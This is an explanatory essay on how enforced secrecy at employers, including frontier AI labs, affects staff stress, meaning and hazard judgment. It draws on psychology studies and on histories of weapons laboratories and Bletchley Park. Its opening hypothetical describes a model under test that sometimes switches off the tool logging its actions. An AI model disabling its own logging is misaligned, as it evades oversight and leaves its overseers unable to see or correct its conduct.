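# How Enforced Secrecy Affects Researchers and Their Safety Judgment

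## Secrecy rules at work and the terms used to describe them

Many employers forbid their staff to discuss parts of their work with outsiders, and some also forbid discussing it with colleagues. These rules protect valuable things, but they can also make it harder to find out whether a piece of work is dangerous.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company is testing a new model and notices that it sometimes switches off the tool that logs its actions. The cause may be a fault in the test setup, or it may be a change that another team made to the training process last week. If it is the training change, the same behavior could appear in every model the company trains from now on. Access to the other team's project is restricted, and the engineer is not on the list, so company rules forbid the engineer to ask what changed and forbid the team to answer. The engineer can either drop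 the matter or report a suspicion without the information that would confirm or dismiss it.

### Secrets, compartments and clearances

*Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) defines an organizational secret as a secret about a workplace practice or activity that an employee must keep from outsiders, other insiders or a mix of the two. The employer imposes this secrecy, whereas people choose to keep their personal secrets. Someone who confides a personal secret often gets help from the listener, but an employee who reveals an organizational secret may lose a job or face prosecution. This difference matters for safety because people often find out whether a worry is justified by talking it through with someone else.

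In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on rules and laws, from informal secrecy, which rests on social norms, as with confidential gossip or a subject everyone knows about but nobody raises. Enforced secrecy is the formal kind. Their chapter on formal secrecy compares its rules to walls and corridors because they block some paths for information and create others.

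A company that keeps its work secret from rivals, journalists and outside scientists loses their criticism, but its own staff can still combine what they know. That becomes harder when the rules also restrict what colleagues can share with one another. The usual way to restrict this is compartmentalization, which means splitting secret information into parts and giving each person access to only some of them. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as an unranked grouping of information that allows finer control over access than classification levels alone. Two people may both hold the highest clearance and still not be allowed to read each other's files.

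The US government has the most detailed written system of secrecy rules, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, lets a person see classified information only under three conditions. An agency head or a delegate must have found the person eligible, a decision commonly called a security clearance. The person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information. The person must also have a need to know, meaning someone has determined that the person requires that specific information for an authorized government task. In practice, whoever already holds the information checks the need to know.

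The last condition, need to know, causes the problem in the engineer's case. It works well when a manager can say in advance who needs which information. A hazard creates a need that nobody had listed, and the person with that need may be unable to prove it without first seeing the information.

The order also limits secrecy. Agencies must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head may disclose it to people who do not meet them. Special access programs, which add restrictions beyond the normal ones for a given level, require a finding that the threat to the information is exceptional, and the agency must review each program every year. Officials face sanctions for knowingly classifying information in violation of the order, as they do for leaking it.

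A private company cannot grant clearances. It can use NDAs, access lists and the power to dismiss people, and it can write its own need-to-know rules without the order's limits. Some lab employees may be subject to both systems. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models, and lab employees will need a clearance to see the classified parts of that process.

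### What a frontier AI lab guards

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their most compact secret is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Labs also guard their training methods, the choices of data, software and procedure that make one model better than another. In addition, they guard ordinary commercial plans and dangerous findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards or evidence of what a model can contribute to a weapon.

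Different kinds of confidential information come up in the same conversations. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists, from a criminal complaint, the topics discussed at meetings in one executive conference room: proprietary research, product plans, technical progress, the company's capabilities and priorities, and its dealings with governments and business partners. A rule against repeating anything said in such a room would cover both a price negotiation and a safety problem.

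Labs also run models that outsiders may never have heard of. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system is past the development stage and doing real work, such as writing the company's code. It often has fewer safeguards than a public product and more access, including the ability to change experimental code or start training runs. It also doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that let outsiders study a public product. Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as of January 2026 and concluded that regulators could not reliably find out for themselves which internal systems existed or what they could do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. The first people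 able to notice a hazard in an internal system are therefore usually employees, who are bound by the secrecy rules.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for strict secrecy rules, even between colleagues, is that a colleague may steal the information. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account. According to the trial evidence in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described the chips, networking hardware and software with which Google trains large AI models. During that time, Ding was also discussing a senior post at one Chinese company and founding another, and he told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would produce an AI supercomputer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of trade-secret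 theft and economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stood. Ding received a 12-month sentence, and the government is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

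The OpenAI complaint also concerns an insider. In September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of the conference room's television. Prosecutors charged an engineer who, they allege, was not authorized to attend meetings there. If the allegation is true, compartmentalization at least forced the engineer to take a risk, which security cameras recorded. In both cases the suspect was already inside, so a rule against talking to outsiders would have protected little by itself. Restricting each employee's access reduces how much any one of them can take.

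US federal agencies alleged in September 2026 that Chinese AI firms were stealing American trade secrets on an industrial scale to save money and reach the market sooner, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). A defender of secrecy can argue that such leaks also harm safety, because they shrink a lab's lead and make it harder to hold a model back for another month of testing.

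Secrecy can also help prevent misuse. A team that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon has to write down what worked, and those notes are themselves dangerous. Model weights carry a similar risk. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which have no trained refusals and comply with any request. If a thief copied one of these powerful models, nobody could recall the copy. Costas and Grey illustrate the general point with a hospital, where keeping patients' records secret is not wrong and most people would think it wrong not to.

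Secrecy also lets researchers try a half-formed idea, fail and try again before a manager builds a plan on it or a rival copies it. It benefits safety work too, since a team that suspects a model of deceiving its testers may want to check quietly before others treat a rumor as fact.

These arguments are good, but they support different rules. Weights are a very large file, so a company can protect them by controlling who can copy it, without limiting what engineers say to each other. A training method can be explained in a few sentences, so protecting it does require restricting talk. The engineer's question to the next team is a harder case because an honest answer would reveal a little of the method and might settle whether there is a hazard. Most of the practical dispute is about how to trade off secrecy against identifying hazards.

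Companies may also misjudge what needs to be secret. Costas and Grey argue that information often gains value because people keep it secret, and that organizations with an ingrained culture of secrecy hide more than their work requires. The US Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy stated in its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that some secrecy is vital to save lives and protect national security, but that too much leaves policymakers without information they need.

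### Four routes to safety judgment

Safety judgment means noticing a hazard, estimating how serious it is, and deciding what to do about it. Someone can fail at any one of these while doing the others well. The engineer has noticed something but cannot estimate how serious it is, and so has little basis for deciding what to do. Secrecy rules might affect safety judgment in four ways.

Secrecy can strain individuals. A person who cannot talk about work at home or with friends may become isolated or tired, and tired people may notice less. But access to secrets can also make work feel important, so the net effect is not obvious in advance.

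Secrecy can also keep related facts apart. An engineer may know about a logging fault while the next team knows about a training change, and neither fact looks alarming alone. The organization can then miss the hazard even if everyone is alert, honest and well rested.

Secrecy can also impair safety judgment by isolating a group. A small team that shares a secret hears mostly from its own members, and the people who might have challenged its estimate of a risk do not know the estimate exists. The team can then weigh the facts badly even when it has all of them.

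Last, someone who notices a hazard and judges it serious may not report it, because they fear breaking an NDA or don't know who is allowed to hear about it. This can happen even when the rules permit the report, if employees believe the rules forbid it.

A remedy for one of these may not help with another. Counseling would not have told the engineer what the other team changed, and promising to protect people who report problems does not help someone who lacks the information needed to notice a problem.

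### The evidence and its limits

Research on secrecy at work is thin, and *Bringing Secrecy into the Open* (Costas and Grey, 2014) describes it as fragmented. It comes from several kinds of sources, which are prone to different errors.

In one experiment, Slepian and colleagues recruited 800 full-time employees in the United States and Britain, showed some an advertisement for a job that required secrecy and others one that did not mention it, and asked how the job would feel. Because participants were assigned to the versions at random, a difference in their answers can be attributed to the secrecy requirement. But predicting how an imaginary job would feel is very different from working under an access list for a year. In two further experiments, participants recalled real secrets, which is more realistic but depends on memory.

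The same paper includes surveys of people who hold such jobs. The largest drew on a 2016 questionnaire that a US agency sent to 37,397 federal employees. Only 38.7 percent completed it, and they may differ from those who did not. Employees with secrecy duties scored about 0.06 points higher on a five-point scale of work stress than others in the same agency, a difference detectable in a large sample but one that a single employee would hardly feel. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it also cannot establish that secrecy caused the difference.

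Official inquiries are usually the best source on what happened in a particular failure, because they can often obtain documents and testimony that no academic would get. But they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, since most begin after something has gone wrong, and a compartment that stopped a theft and did no harm prompts no inquiry. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

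Memoirs describe daily life under secrecy better than questionnaires do, but each gives only one person's account, often written decades later. Readers may also never see the most telling passages, because the NDAs that people sign to get access to classified information can require them to submit manuscripts for government review before publication.

Press accounts are often the only way to learn what happens inside a lab. They may rely on anonymous sources, some with a grievance, whose claims readers cannot check. They also go out of date quickly. Someone who stopped reading about the Ding case in January 2026 would not know that the espionage verdict no longer stands.

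Almost none of this evidence comes from AI researchers. In the first study by Slepian and colleagues, technology workers of all kinds made up 3 percent of 592 participants, or about eighteen people. Costas and Grey did their own fieldwork in an intelligence agency and in professional services firms. Slepian and colleagues measured feelings about work, such as stress and meaning, not decisions about hazards. Applying any of this evidence to a frontier lab is therefore an inference. Findings about how groups combine scattered facts probably transfer best, since they depend little on occupation. Findings about stress or fear depend on pay, job security and the penalty for talking, which may differ greatly between a frontier lab and a federal agency.

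## Stress, isolation and status among people who keep an employer's secrets

A secrecy rule could damage safety judgment by wearing down the people who have to follow it. Psychologists have studied the strain of keeping secrets since at least the 1990s, but they have mostly studied personal secrets, such as an affair or a debt, and much less often secrets that an employer imposes. The research on personal secrets suggests why keeping a secret might be tiring, although its explanations don't all apply equally well to a job.

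### Personal secrets

In the 1990s the psychologists Lane and Wegner proposed that much of the trouble with keeping a secret comes from trying not to think about it. Harvard University's *Psychology of Secrecy*, a summary of Wegner's research, explains that someone around people who must not find out tries to put the secret out of mind, so that no word or gesture gives it away. But suppressing a thought can make it keep returning. The person becomes preoccupied with the secret and starts to exaggerate its importance.

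Experimenters have studied secrecy in the laboratory by giving volunteers something to hide, such as the word "mountain". Slepian, Chun and Mason, in *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), objected that such a secret is trivial and that the volunteers didn't choose to keep it. The second objection matters less for research on workplaces, because employees don't choose their employer's secrets either. The laboratory task mainly lacks the stakes of a workplace secret, which an employee can lose a job for revealing.

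Slepian, Chun and Mason also thought that earlier researchers had studied the wrong moment. They defined secrecy as an intention to conceal information, which a person has even when alone. They drew up a list of 38 common kinds of secret from those that 2,000 people described. They gave the list to online samples of 200 people, who had about 13 of the 38 kinds at the time and had told nobody about roughly five of them. For each current secret, participants in two of the samples estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden it while with the person they were keeping it from, and how often it had come to mind when that person was absent. Later studies asked the same two questions of visitors to New York's Central Park and people keeping a secret from their partner.

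| Sample | Period | Times hidden | Times it came to mind elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 people online, 2,636 secrets | Month | 1.77 | 4.24 |
| 195 people online, 2,613 secrets | Month | 2.44 | 4.82 |
| Central Park visitors, 450 secrets | Month | 4.47 | 5.60 |
| 128 people with a secret from their partner | Month | 7.00 | 13.05 |
| Five-night diary, secret from a partner | Day | 0.92 | 2.09 |

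In every sample, people thought about their secrets more often than they hid them, though the difference was small in the Central Park sample. The diary is useful because people can't accurately remember a month of passing thoughts. Its flaw is that counts of both thinking about and hiding secrets rose over the five days, perhaps because the nightly questions kept reminding people of the secret.

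Participants in the first three samples also rated how each secret had affected their well-being, from −6 to +6. In the two online samples, each additional thought about a secret per month was associated with a rating 0.02 or 0.03 points lower, so ten more thoughts would correspond to a rating 0.2 or 0.3 points lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. How often people hid the secret had no detectable association with the ratings once the analysis controlled for how often they thought about it.

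It is hard to tell from this which came first, because a secret that is already making someone miserable will probably come to mind more often. In *Secrecy in Everyday Life*, Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024) criticized the field's reliance on long-term memory and instead followed people closely through daily life. A summary on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people were more likely to think about their secrets when they felt worse about them than usual, and hid them more when they spent more time than usual with the people they were keeping them from. The first finding is at least as consistent with bad feelings bringing a secret to mind as with the reverse.

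Secrets kept for work may not do the same harm. Slepian and colleagues argue that thinking about a secret hurts partly because it reminds people that they are being inauthentic with someone close to them. An engineer who tells a spouse "I can't talk about that project" isn't pretending, though one who has to invent a cover story is, and so might suffer more. The list of 38 kinds of secrets also left out those kept on someone else's behalf, which are closer to an employee's.

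Slepian and Greenaway (2018), in *The benefits and burdens of keeping others’ secrets*, studied more than 600 participants who held more than 10,000 secrets for other people. Being a confidant brought participants closer to the person who had confided in them, but it was also a burden. Stewart, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Secrets and Their Consequences in Healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies of what patients confide to staff. Health workers saw these confidences as either a privilege or a burden, and they looked for trusted confidants of their own. Only 10 of the 76 studies had health workers as participants, so this evidence is limited.

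### Which part of a secret is the burden

Bedrov and Gable (2023), in *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, tried to measure the weight of a secret directly. Their Secrecy Burden Scale has 18 questions, which fall into four groups:

- the secret's daily impact, including the effort of keeping it;
- its effect on relations with the people who don't know;
- the pressure to reveal it;
- the consequences the keeper expects if it comes out.

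Bedrov and Gable then tested whether the scale could predict how people would feel later. At the start, 209 people with a personal secret completed it along with questionnaires on anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being. Two to three and a half weeks later, 190 of them answered again. The researchers excluded 31 who had by then told the other person all or part of the secret, which left 159. They also adjusted for how anxious or depressed each person had been at the start, because anxious people may find any secret more burdensome.

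Before collecting the data, they had predicted that all four kinds of burden would lead to more anxiety and depression, but daily impact and pressure to reveal did not reliably predict either. Each extra point for strained relations, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.28 more points of anxiety and 0.31 more of depression at follow-up. For expected consequences, the figures were 0.22 and 0.18. None of the four predicted later satisfaction or closeness in the relationship, or "flourishing", a broad sense that life is going well. The abstract's claim that every factor predicted anxiety and depression is true only of the raw correlations, before the adjustment.

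The daily effort of hiding a secret, which is the most obvious demand of a secrecy rule, did not predict later anxiety. Fear of what would happen if the secret got out did predict it, and employees bound by a secrecy rule have good reason for that fear. But the participants were keeping negative secrets about themselves, so applying the result to employees is a guess. Strained relations were the strongest predictor but also the least reliably measured, because answers to the three questions about them agreed poorly with one another in this sample.

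### Two opposing effects of an employer's secret

*Secrets at Work* (2024) directly tests how keeping an employer's secrets affects people. Slepian and colleagues proposed that this secrecy can increase stress by isolating people and make work more meaningful by giving them status. People grow close by telling each other about their lives, including their work, so someone who can't do this may feel cut off, and isolated people tend to find the same events more stressful. But an employer who trusts someone with restricted information also signals that the person matters, and people who feel they matter tend to find their work more meaningful. If both effects occur, secrecy could make a job more stressful and more meaningful while leaving overall satisfaction about the same.

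The paper reports seven studies with 12,211 participants, over two-thirds of them from one survey of US federal employees. In the first study, 592 employees reported on 3,046 work secrets, of which 563 were no longer secret. Comparing current and former secrets is sensible because both were once worth hiding, so their content should be similar. Current secrets scored 0.14 points higher on isolation and 0.19 points higher on status than former ones, which is roughly a tenth and a seventh of a standard deviation, respectively.

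A week later, 496 of the employees rated how stressful and how meaningful each secret was. Current secrets were not reliably more stressful than former ones, and they were more meaningful only in some versions of the analysis. The support for the two paths, through isolation to stress and through status to meaning, comes from multiplying two estimates for each. Each extra point of isolation went with 0.31 more points of stress, so the 0.14-point difference in isolation corresponds to about 0.04 points of stress on a seven-point scale. The same calculation for status (0.19 times 0.20) gives about 0.04 points of meaning. Both indirect effects were statistically significant, though the one for stress only barely. Columbia Business School said in a press release that the study showed work secrets raise stress, which is a stronger claim than the direct comparison supports.

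Another problem with the status result is that one rating behind it nearly restates the definition of a secret. Participants rated whether "only a special set of people" knew the secret and whether only high-status people knew it. Something that has since become public can hardly score high on the first rating, so current secrets would score higher than former ones even if nobody felt more important for knowing them. Participants in later studies were instead asked whether they gained status from the secret, or expected to feel high-status in a job, which avoids this problem.

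In one experiment, people saw a job advertisement for a paralegal, executive assistant, business analyst or software engineer. Those who were told the job required secrecy expected to feel more isolated than those who were not, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. They also expected more status, by 0.38 points, and more meaning, by 0.25. They did not expect more stress; the difference was −0.02 points. Slepian and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about the jobs may have hidden any effect on stress. Participants may equally have expected a confidential job to be lonelier but not more stressful.

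In the experiment closest to compartmentalization, 460 employees each recalled one secret of a randomly assigned type: an employer's secret kept only from outsiders, an employer's secret also kept from some colleagues, or a secret a coworker had confided. Average isolation was 2.34 for the outsiders-only secrets, 2.78 for those also kept from colleagues, and 1.96 for the coworker's. The difference between the two kinds of employer's secret is about a quarter of a standard deviation, larger than any effect in the first study. They did not differ detectably in status, stress or meaning. If that result is right, barriers between colleagues increase isolation without adding to the sense of status that might make up for it.

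This comparison needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had not predicted its result. They randomly assigned which kind of secret people were asked to recall, but not what kind of job people had, and the secrets people hide from colleagues may be more serious, about layoffs for example. Nearly a quarter of the people asked for an employer's secret said they had none that fitted, and were excluded from the analysis.

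In a further experiment, 607 people recalled a secret belonging to their employer, a coworker, a friend or their family. Employers' secrets produced the strongest feelings of status and meaning. Their ratings were 1.18 points higher than those for family secrets on status and 0.59 points higher on meaning, both large differences. Across the whole paper, secrecy was linked more consistently to meaning than to stress, with a direct link in six of seven tests for meaning and three of five for stress.

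### How large the effects are in real jobs

The federal survey has the most participants and studied people in actual jobs, so it gives the best estimate of how large the effects are. It counted employees as having secrecy duties if they said that their job involved information that the law or an executive order requires them to keep secret for defense or foreign affairs, or that their agency had asked them to sign an NDA in the past two years. About 35 percent met at least one of these criteria. All respondents also answered three questions on stress, three on meaning and one on job satisfaction, each on a five-point scale.

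Employees with secrecy duties scored slightly higher on stress (by 0.057 points) than colleagues in the same agency without such duties, and 0.128 points higher on meaning. The standard deviation was 1.00 for stress and 0.85 for meaning, so the differences are about 0.06 and 0.15 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random employee with secrecy duties will be more stressed than a random employee without them about 52 times in 100, and will score higher on meaning about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

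Other features of a job mattered more than secrecy. When Slepian and colleagues adjusted for rank, age, experience and similar factors, supervisors scored 0.23 points higher on stress than employees who supervised nobody, between three and four times the difference for secrecy. The link between secrecy and stress also depends on comparing employees within the same agency. When all employees are compared regardless of agency, the correlation is 0.009, practically zero. Comparing within agencies is reasonable because agencies differ in many ways, but a finding that depends on it deserves some caution. The difference in meaning appears in both comparisons. It shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.09 standard deviations after the adjustment for rank and the other factors, so part of it probably reflects seniority.

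Job satisfaction did not differ consistently between people in secrecy jobs and other workers. The survey's figures suggest that the effects of extra stress and extra meaning were small and partly offset each other. Each point of stress went with 0.373 points less satisfaction, and each point of meaning with 0.655 points more. At those rates, the extra stress of a secrecy job would subtract about 0.02 points and the extra meaning would add about 0.08. The net gain of about 0.06 points is too small for even a survey of more than 8,000 people to distinguish from zero.

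One exploratory result supports the idea that secrecy is stressful because it isolates people. Employees with secrecy duties reported less stress if they engaged more with other people at work, but there was no such link among other employees. This may also be because less stressed people are more sociable. The result is one reason the paper advises managers to build support among people who share a secret.

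A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. The survey grouped people who had once signed a routine NDA with people whose whole working lives are classified. People who found secrecy unbearable may also have quit before the survey reached them. Both would make the average effect smaller than the effect on people under the tightest rules. The average could also overstate the effects of secrecy, because organizations may give secrets to people in demanding, important jobs that would be stressful and meaningful anyway.

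### What the studies can support

Nearly all of these results come from people describing their own feelings. Someone in a gloomy mood may rate a secret as both isolating and stressful, so the two ratings will be correlated even if neither isolation nor stress causes the other. The week between questionnaires in the first study reduces this problem but can't remove it. The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. In the experiment on secrets kept from coworkers, Slepian and colleagues found that the data also fit the reverse order, with stress leading to isolation and meaning leading to status. The reverse order did not fit consistently in their other studies.

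Few participants resembled AI researchers, so the two paths may also work differently at a frontier AI lab. Researchers usually gain status in their field by publishing and discussing their results, so a rule against both could lower their status among outside peers while raising it inside the company. Their friends may also work in the same field. Bedrov and Gable cite research in which keeping another person's secret felt more burdensome when the keeper's social circle overlapped with that person's, probably because the subject came up more often. An engineer whose housemates work at rival labs would be in a similar position.

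### From stress to judgment

The studies of employers' secrets measured feelings, not decisions, so linking them to safety judgment also requires showing that feeling strained leads people to judge badly.

The most direct evidence comes from people who were actively hiding something. In *Secret-keeping depletes mental resources*, Segelken (2013) described research by the psychologists Clayton Critcher and Melissa Ferguson in which hiding one's sexual orientation, or merely avoiding a forbidden word, could cause lapses in stamina, intellectual sharpness, self-control and even email manners. The article includes a warning that concealment "might impair your judgment". Concealment likely has these effects because the person has to watch for slips and suppress them while doing something else.

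This kind of fatigue should matter little when an engineer reads logs alone, because the engineer isn't hiding anything from anyone. If the laboratory effect carries over to work, it should appear in meetings where some people have access to a project and others don't, because the engineer has to follow the discussion while checking each sentence before speaking. Teams might also use these meetings to share what they know about a possible hazard.

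Stray thoughts about a secret could improve or impair judgment. According to research that Slepian and colleagues review, people whose minds wander do worse at the task in front of them but can be better at solving problems creatively. An engineer who keeps thinking about a strange test result while cooking dinner at home may pay less attention to the cooking but work out what went wrong with the test.

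Preoccupation may also distort estimates. *The Hidden Effects of Recalling Secrets* (Slepian, Masicampo and Galinsky, 2016) reports three experiments with 3,000 participants, in which people who recalled secrets that preoccupied them made more extreme judgments about their surroundings. If something similar happened with risks, an employee might be as likely to overrate a hazard as to miss one. But judging one's surroundings is very different from judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

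It would be a strong effect if an increase of one standard deviation in ordinary work stress lowered the quality of a person's hazard judgments by half a standard deviation. Even then, the rise of 0.06 standard deviations in the federal survey would lower it by only about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for an employer to notice. The gain in meaning was larger than the rise in stress, and could outweigh the loss if meaningful work makes people more careful.

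The calculation covers only the average employee. Safety sometimes depends on one person, such as the only reviewer with access to both halves of a problem, and that person may be under much more strain than average. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to think that the stress of secrecy makes most employees worse at judging hazards.

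## Morale in classified laboratories and intelligence agencies

The small average effects in the federal survey may not hold for people who do only classified work. At a nuclear weapons laboratory or a codebreaking center, nearly everyone works under strict secrecy. Anthropologists, historians and government reviewers have described a few such places in detail. Their accounts can't be used to estimate an average effect, but they show how people lived with secrecy for years. They also help distinguish the strain of keeping secrets from the fear of punishment for mishandling them.

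### Marriage, pride and careers at the weapons laboratories

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent years fearing death in a nuclear war. At a debate in a local high school, Gusterson met a scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, who sincerely believed that the work there was honorable. Three years later, in 1987, Gusterson moved to Livermore to study its weapons scientists. MIT News reported this account when the resulting book, *Nuclear Rites*, came out.

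Formal and informal rules kept Livermore scientists from discussing their work with outsiders, including their spouses. One wife first learned what her husband's project was when she sat in on his interview with the anthropologist Gusterson, according to a review of Gusterson's book in MIT Technology Review. If her husband could describe the project to an anthropologist, he could probably have told her about it earlier. People who get used to silence may keep quiet about more than the rules require.

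According to the same review, Livermore's security checks supported scientists' pride in their skill and patriotism by reminding them that they belonged to a select community, but also led them to watch their own behavior and avoid anything that might look suspicious, such as going to a meeting of peace activists. The pride fits the survey finding that employers' secrets can make work more meaningful. The self-policing is a drawback that the surveys did not measure, and it affects activities that have nothing to do with guarding documents.

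Secrecy also causes small daily nuisances. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organization, reproduces an account by an employee of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, who could not leave highly classified papers on a desk and had to carry them to the bathroom.

During the Second World War, censors read the mail of staff at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff "volunteered" to leave outgoing letters unsealed and to let censors open incoming ones. His wife, who was ill with tuberculosis and living nearby, wrote that it was hard to write when she felt someone was looking over her shoulder. A censor once removed her shopping list, which included glycerine and hot dogs, because he took it for a code. Feynman told these stories as comedy and said that most of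 the trouble ended within a few weeks.

Weapons designers who can't publish can show their best work only to colleagues with the right clearance, so those few colleagues largely decide who is good. One employee told Baker and Hamilton (2000), who reviewed security at Los Alamos in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, that the nuclear weapons business is a guild system that takes a long time to build. Such a system can bind colleagues closely, because juniors depend on seniors to train them and vouch for them. It probably also makes disagreement riskier, because someone who loses the group's respect can't appeal to outside readers and may have little to show another employer.

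### Working without knowing the purpose at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, is the best-studied example of a large organization that told most of its staff little about its work. It grew from fewer than 200 people in 1939 to around 10,000 by the end of 1944 (Grey and Sturdy, 2006, *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*). Lamont (2012), reviewing Christopher Grey's book *Decoding Organization* in *What can Bletchley Park teach us about organisations and organisational life*, notes that three quarters of the staff were women, that they worked in 47 fairly independent sections, and that many or most of them knew nothing about the breaking of the German Enigma cipher, for which Bletchley is now famous.

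*Security at Bletchley Park*, a blog on the history of signals intelligence, notes that few of the staff said anything about their wartime work for thirty years (siginthistorian, 2022). Grey's book describes a couple who had both worked there and didn't tell each other for thirty years.

Lamont's summary of Grey gives two reasons why the organization held together. One was the war, which gave everyone a common aim even when they did not know how their task served it. The other was friendship. Some section heads had known each other at university and used those ties to settle disputes that the confused chain of command could not. For example, the heads of the naval and army sections agreed between themselves how to share the scarce machines that both needed to attack Enigma.

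People near the top benefited most from those friendships. Many other jobs were as dull as factory work, and the people doing them could say almost nothing about the tedium to outsiders. In *The Bletchley Chapter of 'People Against Uncongenial Work'*, siginthistorian (2024) writes that the people with the most menial jobs also knew the least about what their work contributed, and suggests that Bletchley might have struggled without the wartime regulations that let the government direct people into jobs. Bletchley's success is therefore weak evidence about modern employers, whose staff can resign if they are given tedious work and no explanation.

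Some people enjoyed the mystery. The museum at Bletchley Park (2024) published the recollections of a veteran who arrived in 1944 without knowing what the job was and was intrigued that nobody was allowed to talk about it. After a few days' introduction to codebreaking, the recruit joined a department whose staff were told that they alone worked entirely from British sources. Even a little information like this can make people feel that they have a special place in a large organization.

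Even staff who knew the purpose of their work did not always cooperate. In May 1943 managers at Bletchley installed electric time stamps to see where decoded messages were getting held up. An internal history by Nigel de Grey, which siginthistorian quotes at length, records that Hut 6, one of the main codebreaking sections, ignored the stamps so often that tests of a faster service broke down three times. Hut 8, another main section, locked its machine in a cupboard. The university-trained staff who ran both sections understood the value of the messages better than almost anyone else at Bletchley, but they apparently didn't see the point of the stamps. An employer who wants people to follow a tedious procedure may therefore have to explain the procedure as well as the mission.

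Historians of Bletchley rely partly on memories recorded decades after the war. Grey and Sturdy used archives and about 200 existing interviews, and also questioned veterans. The youngest of these veterans was in her late seventies, and Grey and Sturdy urge great caution with this testimony. Veterans who stay in touch with a veterans' network may also remember Bletchley more fondly than those who never went back.

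### Feynman's computing group

The best-known story about telling staff the purpose of their work comes from Feynman's memoir. From April 1944, Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to simulate implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The operators were mostly young soldiers with technical training. They ran a deck of cards through machines that added, multiplied and sorted, and each full cycle moved the simulation forward by one small step in time.

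According to Feynman, the Army had told these soldiers nothing, and they were punching numbers they did not understand. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for him to explain the project. The soldiers became excited, worked at night without supervision and began to invent better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months.

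Going from three problems in nine months to nine in three months is a ninefold increase in rate, which Feynman called nearly ten times as fast. But two historians at Los Alamos have since published counts that make the change look smaller. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the group had completed eight problems by the end of 1944, and *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that it then completed twelve between April and July 1945.

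| Source | Slow period | Fast period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months (0.33 per month) | 9 problems in 3 months (3 per month) | 9 times |
| Lewis for 1944, Archer for 1945 | 8 problems in about 9 months (0.89 per month) | 12 problems in 4 months (3 per month) | 3.4 times |

Both rows give the same rate for the fast period. They disagree about how slow the group had been before, which a new manager could easily misremember in his own favor. A rise of about three and a half times is still large, but the talk was not the only thing that changed:

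- New multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. They removed several manual steps, and two of them could divide, which the old ones could not.
- Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel in January 1945. By Feynman's account, Frankel had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that nobody was supervising the work. Lewis adds that Frankel reportedly got on badly with the soldiers.
- The operators had gained experience. Lewis reports that their first problem took three months, so they must have completed the other seven of 1944 more quickly.
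- The first atomic test was due in July 1945, and everyone was under pressure to finish.

Archer thinks Feynman probably gave the talk in March 1945, when the group completed no problems. If so, the new machines and the new manager had been in place for some time before output jumped, which is some evidence that the talk helped. But the group may have finished nothing that month only because several problems were still under way.

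The most important new method was to run two or three problems at once. Until then, some machines had stood idle while the operators waited for cards to come round. The soldiers began to use a different color of card for each problem, so that a second and third deck could fill the gaps. Running three problems together could almost triple the number finished per month, which would account for nearly all of the 3.4-fold rise, but it did not make any single problem faster. When a colleague assumed from the monthly totals that a problem took two or three weeks, Feynman replied that each one took much longer.

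The talk may have made the soldiers care enough to look for improvements and so led them to the colored cards, which would be consistent with Feynman's explanation. If they would have tried the cards anyway, the talk deserves much less credit. The histories don't settle this, and Lewis presents the talk's effect as Feynman's opinion.

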